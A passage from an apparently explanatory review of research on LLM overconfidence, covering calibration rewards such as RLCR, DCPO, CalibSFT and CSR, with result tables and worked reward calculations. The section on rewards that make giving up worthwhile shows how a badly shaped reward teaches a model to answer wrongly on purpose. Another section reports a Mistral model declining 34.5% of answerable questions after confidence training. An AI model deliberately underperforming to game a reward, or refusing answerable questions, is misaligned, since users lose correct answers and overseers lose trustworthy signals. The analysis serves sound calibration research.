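| Source of confidence | Original, "mother" | Original, "father" | Twin, "mother" | Twin, "father" | Unfamiliar story, wrong answer |
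|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate assessment | high | low | low | high | low |
| Familiar answer | high | low | high | low | low |
| Familiar puzzle | high | high | high | high | low |
| High default | high | high | high | high | high |

If the results fit the third row, the investigator could suppress the familiarity features on the twin. If confidence falls but the model still answers "mother", that would suggest that familiarity raises the confidence but something else selects the answer. If the model switches to "father", the features help sustain the template itself. As a control, the investigator could suppress equally active features that don't respond to familiarity.

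## What attempted fixes show about the cause

Attempts to fix these errors also test what causes them. If removing one part of training eliminates the failure, that part contributed to it. Bereket and Leskovec found this when they removed the division step from GRPO.

Most fixes add something to training rather than remove a suspected cause, which makes their results harder to interpret. A new penalty can cancel overconfidence that came from an earlier stage of training, so its success doesn't show that the old reward was the cause. To find out, researchers also need to know how confident the model was before either version of the training.

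### Rewarding accurate confidence

A right-or-wrong reward ignores the confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a term for it. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model answers, states a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the squared gap averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the average reward is

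p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)²

In the earlier example, answer A was right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. A model that answers A and states 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while one that states 100% earns 0.20. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both would earn 0.60.

RLCR should still push the model to answer A every time. If the model states its confidence accurately, an answer with probability p of being correct earns an expected reward of p², so always answering A earns 0.36. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, also with accurate confidence, earns only 0.28. The model would correctly state 60% confidence in A, but every sample would be A.

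Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both relevant ones for a third of the questions, only one for another third, and neither for the rest. They also tested the models on six sets of questions in trivia, mathematics, science and common sense that the models had not been trained on.

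| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and more than halved it on other tasks, with little effect on accuracy. The error on other tasks was still large, at 0.21, and the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers to unfamiliar questions often added up to more than 100%.

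The first row complicates the obvious conclusion about the cause. If the models were overconfident at every level, adding accuracy and ECE gives their average stated confidence. That is about 93% for the base model and about 100% after training with the right-or-wrong reward. The base model already stated very high confidence, and the reward removed what little doubt it expressed. So RLCR shows that a reward can control stated confidence, but not that rewarding correctness produced most of the overconfidence. (Base models can state too much confidence and still be well calibrated by agreement between samples, which is what Nakkiran and colleagues measured.)

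RLCR also prompts the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, and this prompt alone could explain the improvement. To check, the researchers gave the same prompt to the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. Its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

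### Rewards that make giving up worthwhile

A small change to RLCR can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. If the calibration penalty counts double, a model with accurate confidence earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

When the model has a 40% chance of answering correctly, its expected reward is −0.08. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving one whenever its chance of answering correctly is below 50%.

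*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* derives a general condition for avoiding this. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer with confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. If accurate confidence always earns the most, the best average reward is

V(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

and its slope is f(p) − g(p), because a tiny change in confidence has no effect at the optimum. A better chance of being right therefore never lowers the reward as long as right answers earn at least as much as wrong ones at the same confidence. In a sensible reward, f rises with confidence and g falls, so it is enough to check this near q = 0. There, RLCR gives 0 for both. The doubled penalty gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

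The experiments mostly support this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on DeepMath-103K, which contains mathematics problems at three levels of difficulty. Accuracy was 39–53% with a correctness-only reward, 38–51% with RLCR's reward, and almost zero with the doubled penalty. The doubled penalty did hardly any harm on another mathematics set, BigMath, so a bad incentive doesn't always have an effect. One reward that satisfied the condition still reduced accuracy on DeepMath-103K to 23–33%, so the condition doesn't guarantee successful training.

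This training left out the division step that Bereket and Leskovec had traced overconfidence to. The model rewarded only for correctness was still the most overconfident, so that step can't be the only cause.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, which can penalise good reasoning. A right answer with 20% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the other responses in its group are also right but state 90% confidence, they each get 0.99. GRPO then makes the first response less likely, including the reasoning that led to the right answer.

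Ma and colleagues claim that the conflict is more fundamental. They argue that, for an overconfident model, the weight changes that raise accuracy and those that reduce calibration error point in opposing directions. Their proof assumes that the model's more confident responses are more often right, so making those responses rarer would lower average confidence but also accuracy.

However, the proof holds accuracy fixed when it works out how to reduce the calibration error, although raising accuracy would also narrow the gap. Suppose we measure the error as (c − a)², where c is average confidence and a is accuracy, and let both change. The inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when they conflict, is then proportional to

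(c − a)(1 − d)

where d is the average confidence on right responses minus the average on wrong ones. Since d can't exceed 1, the product is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict therefore depends on how we define the calibration objective.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimisation), rewards the reasoning and answer tokens only for correctness. It rewards the confidence tokens separately, for being close to a target that combines the response's own correctness with the share of right answers in its group. On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 with DCPO, against 56.5% and 0.139 with RLCR. Removing this separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. This is good evidence that the separation helped in their setup, whether or not the proof explains why.

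The reward for the confidence tokens can itself encourage overconfidence. Suppose that 60% of a group's answers are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 80% for right answers and 30% for wrong ones. The penalty is the absolute difference between the stated confidence and the target, so a model that can't tell whether its answer is right does best by stating 80%. Its average penalty is 0.20, compared with 0.24 if it states the accurate 60%.

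The results are weaker evidence on whether rewarding correctness causes overconfidence. With ordinary GRPO, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372 as accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues emphasise a measure that counts only overconfident groups of answers. For confidence based on token probabilities, this measure rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their formula, it can't be higher than ECE, but they report an ECE of 0.248 for the same type of confidence after training, so it is unclear how they calculated the measure.

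### High confidence before the training starts

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3-8B with both methods, but found no loss of accuracy from RLCR. The model trained with RLCR averaged 65.3% on eight mathematics tests, compared with 64.7% for DCPO and 64.2% for a correctness-only reward. RLCR therefore does not always cause the trade-off that Ma and colleagues reported.

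Wang and colleagues trace the remaining overconfidence to the confidence a model states before this training begins. The three models they examined stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their responses, and their confidence was concentrated at high values even when they were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model tries. The push on the score behind each value is

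(probability of stating it) × (its average reward − the overall average)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model states its confidence as either 95% or 60%. If it states 60% once in a hundred times, training pushes it towards 60% about 25 times more weakly than if it stated each value half the time.

One attempted fix, CalibSFT, adds a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. If 30 answers are right, the researchers relabel the right responses with 80% confidence and the wrong ones with 30%, so the average confidence matches the model's 60% accuracy. They then train the model on equal numbers of responses for each confidence label. The model learns the confidence labels from all the responses, but learns the reasoning only from those with right answers.

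Starting RLCR from CalibSFT lowered its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on the mathematics tests and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight tests of general reasoning. ECE also fell with the other four methods, including DCPO, and accuracy rose slightly. Damani and colleagues had tried a simpler warm-up before RLCR, fine-tuning on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This improved calibration but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar tests from 50.9% to 43.8%.

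CalibSFT is good evidence that the starting point limits what a calibration reward can achieve. It doesn't show that the narrow range of confidence values is the reason, because it also teaches the model more accurate confidence and gives it extra practice on correct solutions. It also doesn't show where the high confidence came from, since Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training.

### Making wrong answers disagree

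The methods so far train the confidence a model states. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) instead trained agreement between samples. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), adds a second reward to the usual one for correctness. This reward is the share of other answers in the group that agree with an answer if it is right, or disagree with it if it is wrong.

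Suppose a model gives eight wrong answers to the altered surgeon puzzle, seven of them "mother" and one "stepmother". Each "mother" gets a reward of 1/7, or 0.14, and "stepmother" gets 1. The reward therefore discourages the model from repeating one wrong answer, which is the behavior a strong template causes. But if all eight answers are "mother", they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from them under GRPO.

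The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and measured agreement between 16 samples on that test and three others. Average ECE on the four tests was:

| | Before training | Correctness only | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.186 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.258 | 0.111 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.206 | 0.130 |

Rewarding correctness alone barely changed calibration here, so most of the overconfidence must have come from earlier training. CSR, which adds a reward for agreement, reduced the overconfidence but left Llama less accurate on HotpotQA (27%, compared with 31% for correctness alone). The agreement reward can't replace the correctness reward, because Llama's accuracy fell to about 3% when it trained on agreement alone.

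Yu and colleagues also report that models trained with RLCR drift towards stating nearly the same confidence for every answer, and that their confidence separated right from wrong answers less well than the untrained models' did. However, they used agreement between samples as the measure for the untrained models and stated confidence for the RLCR models, which may explain some of the difference. Damani and colleagues used stated confidence for both and found that RLCR raised AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.54 to 0.69.

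### A calibrated model can still use the wrong template

Any of these methods can leave a model's answers unchanged. Suppose 95% of the training questions are originals and 5% are altered twins. A model that always gives the usual answer with 95% confidence is calibrated on this mixture and gets an average reward of 0.95² ≈ 0.90 under RLCR.

If the model learns to detect the edits, it can keep giving the usual answer and lower its confidence on the twins to 0%. This raises its average reward to 0.95. Correcting its answers as well would raise the reward to 1.00, so nearly half of the available improvement requires no change in its answers. The low confidence would usefully warn users, but the model would still be using the template. These experiments are evidence about the causes of overconfidence, but they don't show why the model used the template.

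### Training on altered questions

To test what makes a model choose a template, researchers have to change the questions or how they check the answers. Removing paragraphs from HotpotQA questions comes fairly close to this, because it teaches a model to react when a familiar kind of question lacks the evidence it needs. But the reference answer stays the same, so the model learns when to doubt its answer rather than when to give a different one, as an altered twin would require.

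Training a model to doubt can also make it decline to answer too often. When Yu and colleagues tested Rewarding Doubt, an earlier method that rewards only accurate confidence, the Mistral model trained with it declined to answer 34.5% of the HotpotQA questions. In contrast, fine-tuning for reasoning often made models worse at declining to answer the unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench, a 2025 test cited by Damani and colleagues.

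None of the fixes above trained a model on altered twins. The closest controlled results are about other shortcuts. Helff and colleagues prevented one with a stricter checker, and Bachmann and Nagarajan prevented another by reversing the answers. Neither result shows that training on twins would remove a template that works on nearly every other question.

A good test would compare a model trained on twins with one trained on the same number of extra originals. Both should be tested on new twins with the same kind of edit, twins with a different kind, and unedited puzzles. For example, the training twins might change which parent is the surgeon, while some of the test twins change a number or remove a constraint. If training on twins reduces errors only on the kind of edit used in training, the model has probably learned another narrow pattern.

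Results on the unedited puzzles matter as much as results on their edited twins. Suppose the model gives the usual answer to 98% of originals and 60% of twins before training, and to 80% and 20% afterwards. Its error rate has fallen by 40 points on the twins but risen by 18 points on the originals. Selectivity, the difference between the two rates of usual answers, has risen by only 22 points, from 0.38 to 0.60. The other 18 points of apparent improvement on the twins came from the model giving the usual answer less often whether or not the puzzle had changed.

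### A prompt that worked only on its own

Prompting a model or steering its internal components doesn't change its weights, so removing an error this way can't show which training stage produced it. But a successful prompt can show that the model had the knowledge it needed.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts. With no instructions, the model never gave the right answer, which is to drive. A prompt that described the user's car and said it was parked in the driveway produced 6 right answers. A prompt that told the model to write out the Situation, Task, Action and Result (STAR) produced 17, and one that combined all the additions produced 20.

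The Task line was mainly about the car in all 17 right answers to the STAR prompt, but about the person in the three wrong ones. Writing down the goal may have brought the hidden constraint into the reasoning, as Jo argues, but the wording of the goal could also reflect a choice the model had already made.

The STAR prompt did much worse inside a real product. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested Sonnet 4.6 with the STAR prompt alone and got 20 right answers out of 20, then 100 out of 100. When the same instructions were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for InterviewMate, an interview-coaching system, the model was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 times out of 20 with another.

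Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. One response began with "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly worked out that the car had to be there. This explanation is plausible, but the InterviewMate prompt was also much longer and told the model to act as a job candidate. Removing only the instructions to answer first would test whether they caused the error.

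Both studies used a single question without an altered version for comparison, so the prompts may simply have made the model favour driving. Li and colleagues' paired tests, which checked for this bias, found that similar prompts barely improved selectivity. The follow-up also didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without a system prompt, so the newer model may account for some of the perfect score.

### Causes and the fixes that test them

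| Candidate cause | Fix that tests it | Result so far | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward ignores stated confidence | Penalise inaccurate confidence (RLCR) | Damani and colleagues: ECE of 0.03 instead of 0.37 on the training task, and 0.21 instead of 0.46 elsewhere | Strong that the reward controls confidence; weak that it created the overconfidence |
| The reward model prefers high confidence scores | Favour high scores only on better responses | Leng and colleagues: ECE of 0.12 instead of 0.22 on CommonsenseQA | Good for Llama 3 8B |
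| GRPO divides by the spread of rewards | Remove the division | Bereket and Leskovec: ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.04 | Strong, but for one task in which the model predicts probabilities |
| The model rarely states low confidence before reinforcement learning | Teach it the full range first (CalibSFT) | Wang and colleagues: lower ECE with all five methods | Moderate, because the fix changes several things at once |
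| The reward ignores whether wrong answers agree | Reward wrong answers for disagreeing (CSR) | Yu and colleagues: lower average ECE in all three models | Good for short factual questions |
| The checker accepts a shortcut | Use a stricter checker | Helff and colleagues: the shortcut did not develop | Strong for that shortcut; untested for templates |
| Familiar puzzles far outnumber altered ones in training | Add altered twins, or vary the number of copies of the original | No result from the experiments above | Conjecture |
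| The model answers before working out the goal | Prompt it to state the goal first | Jo: 100% alone, 0–30% inside a longer prompt | Weak, because it rests on one question without an altered twin |
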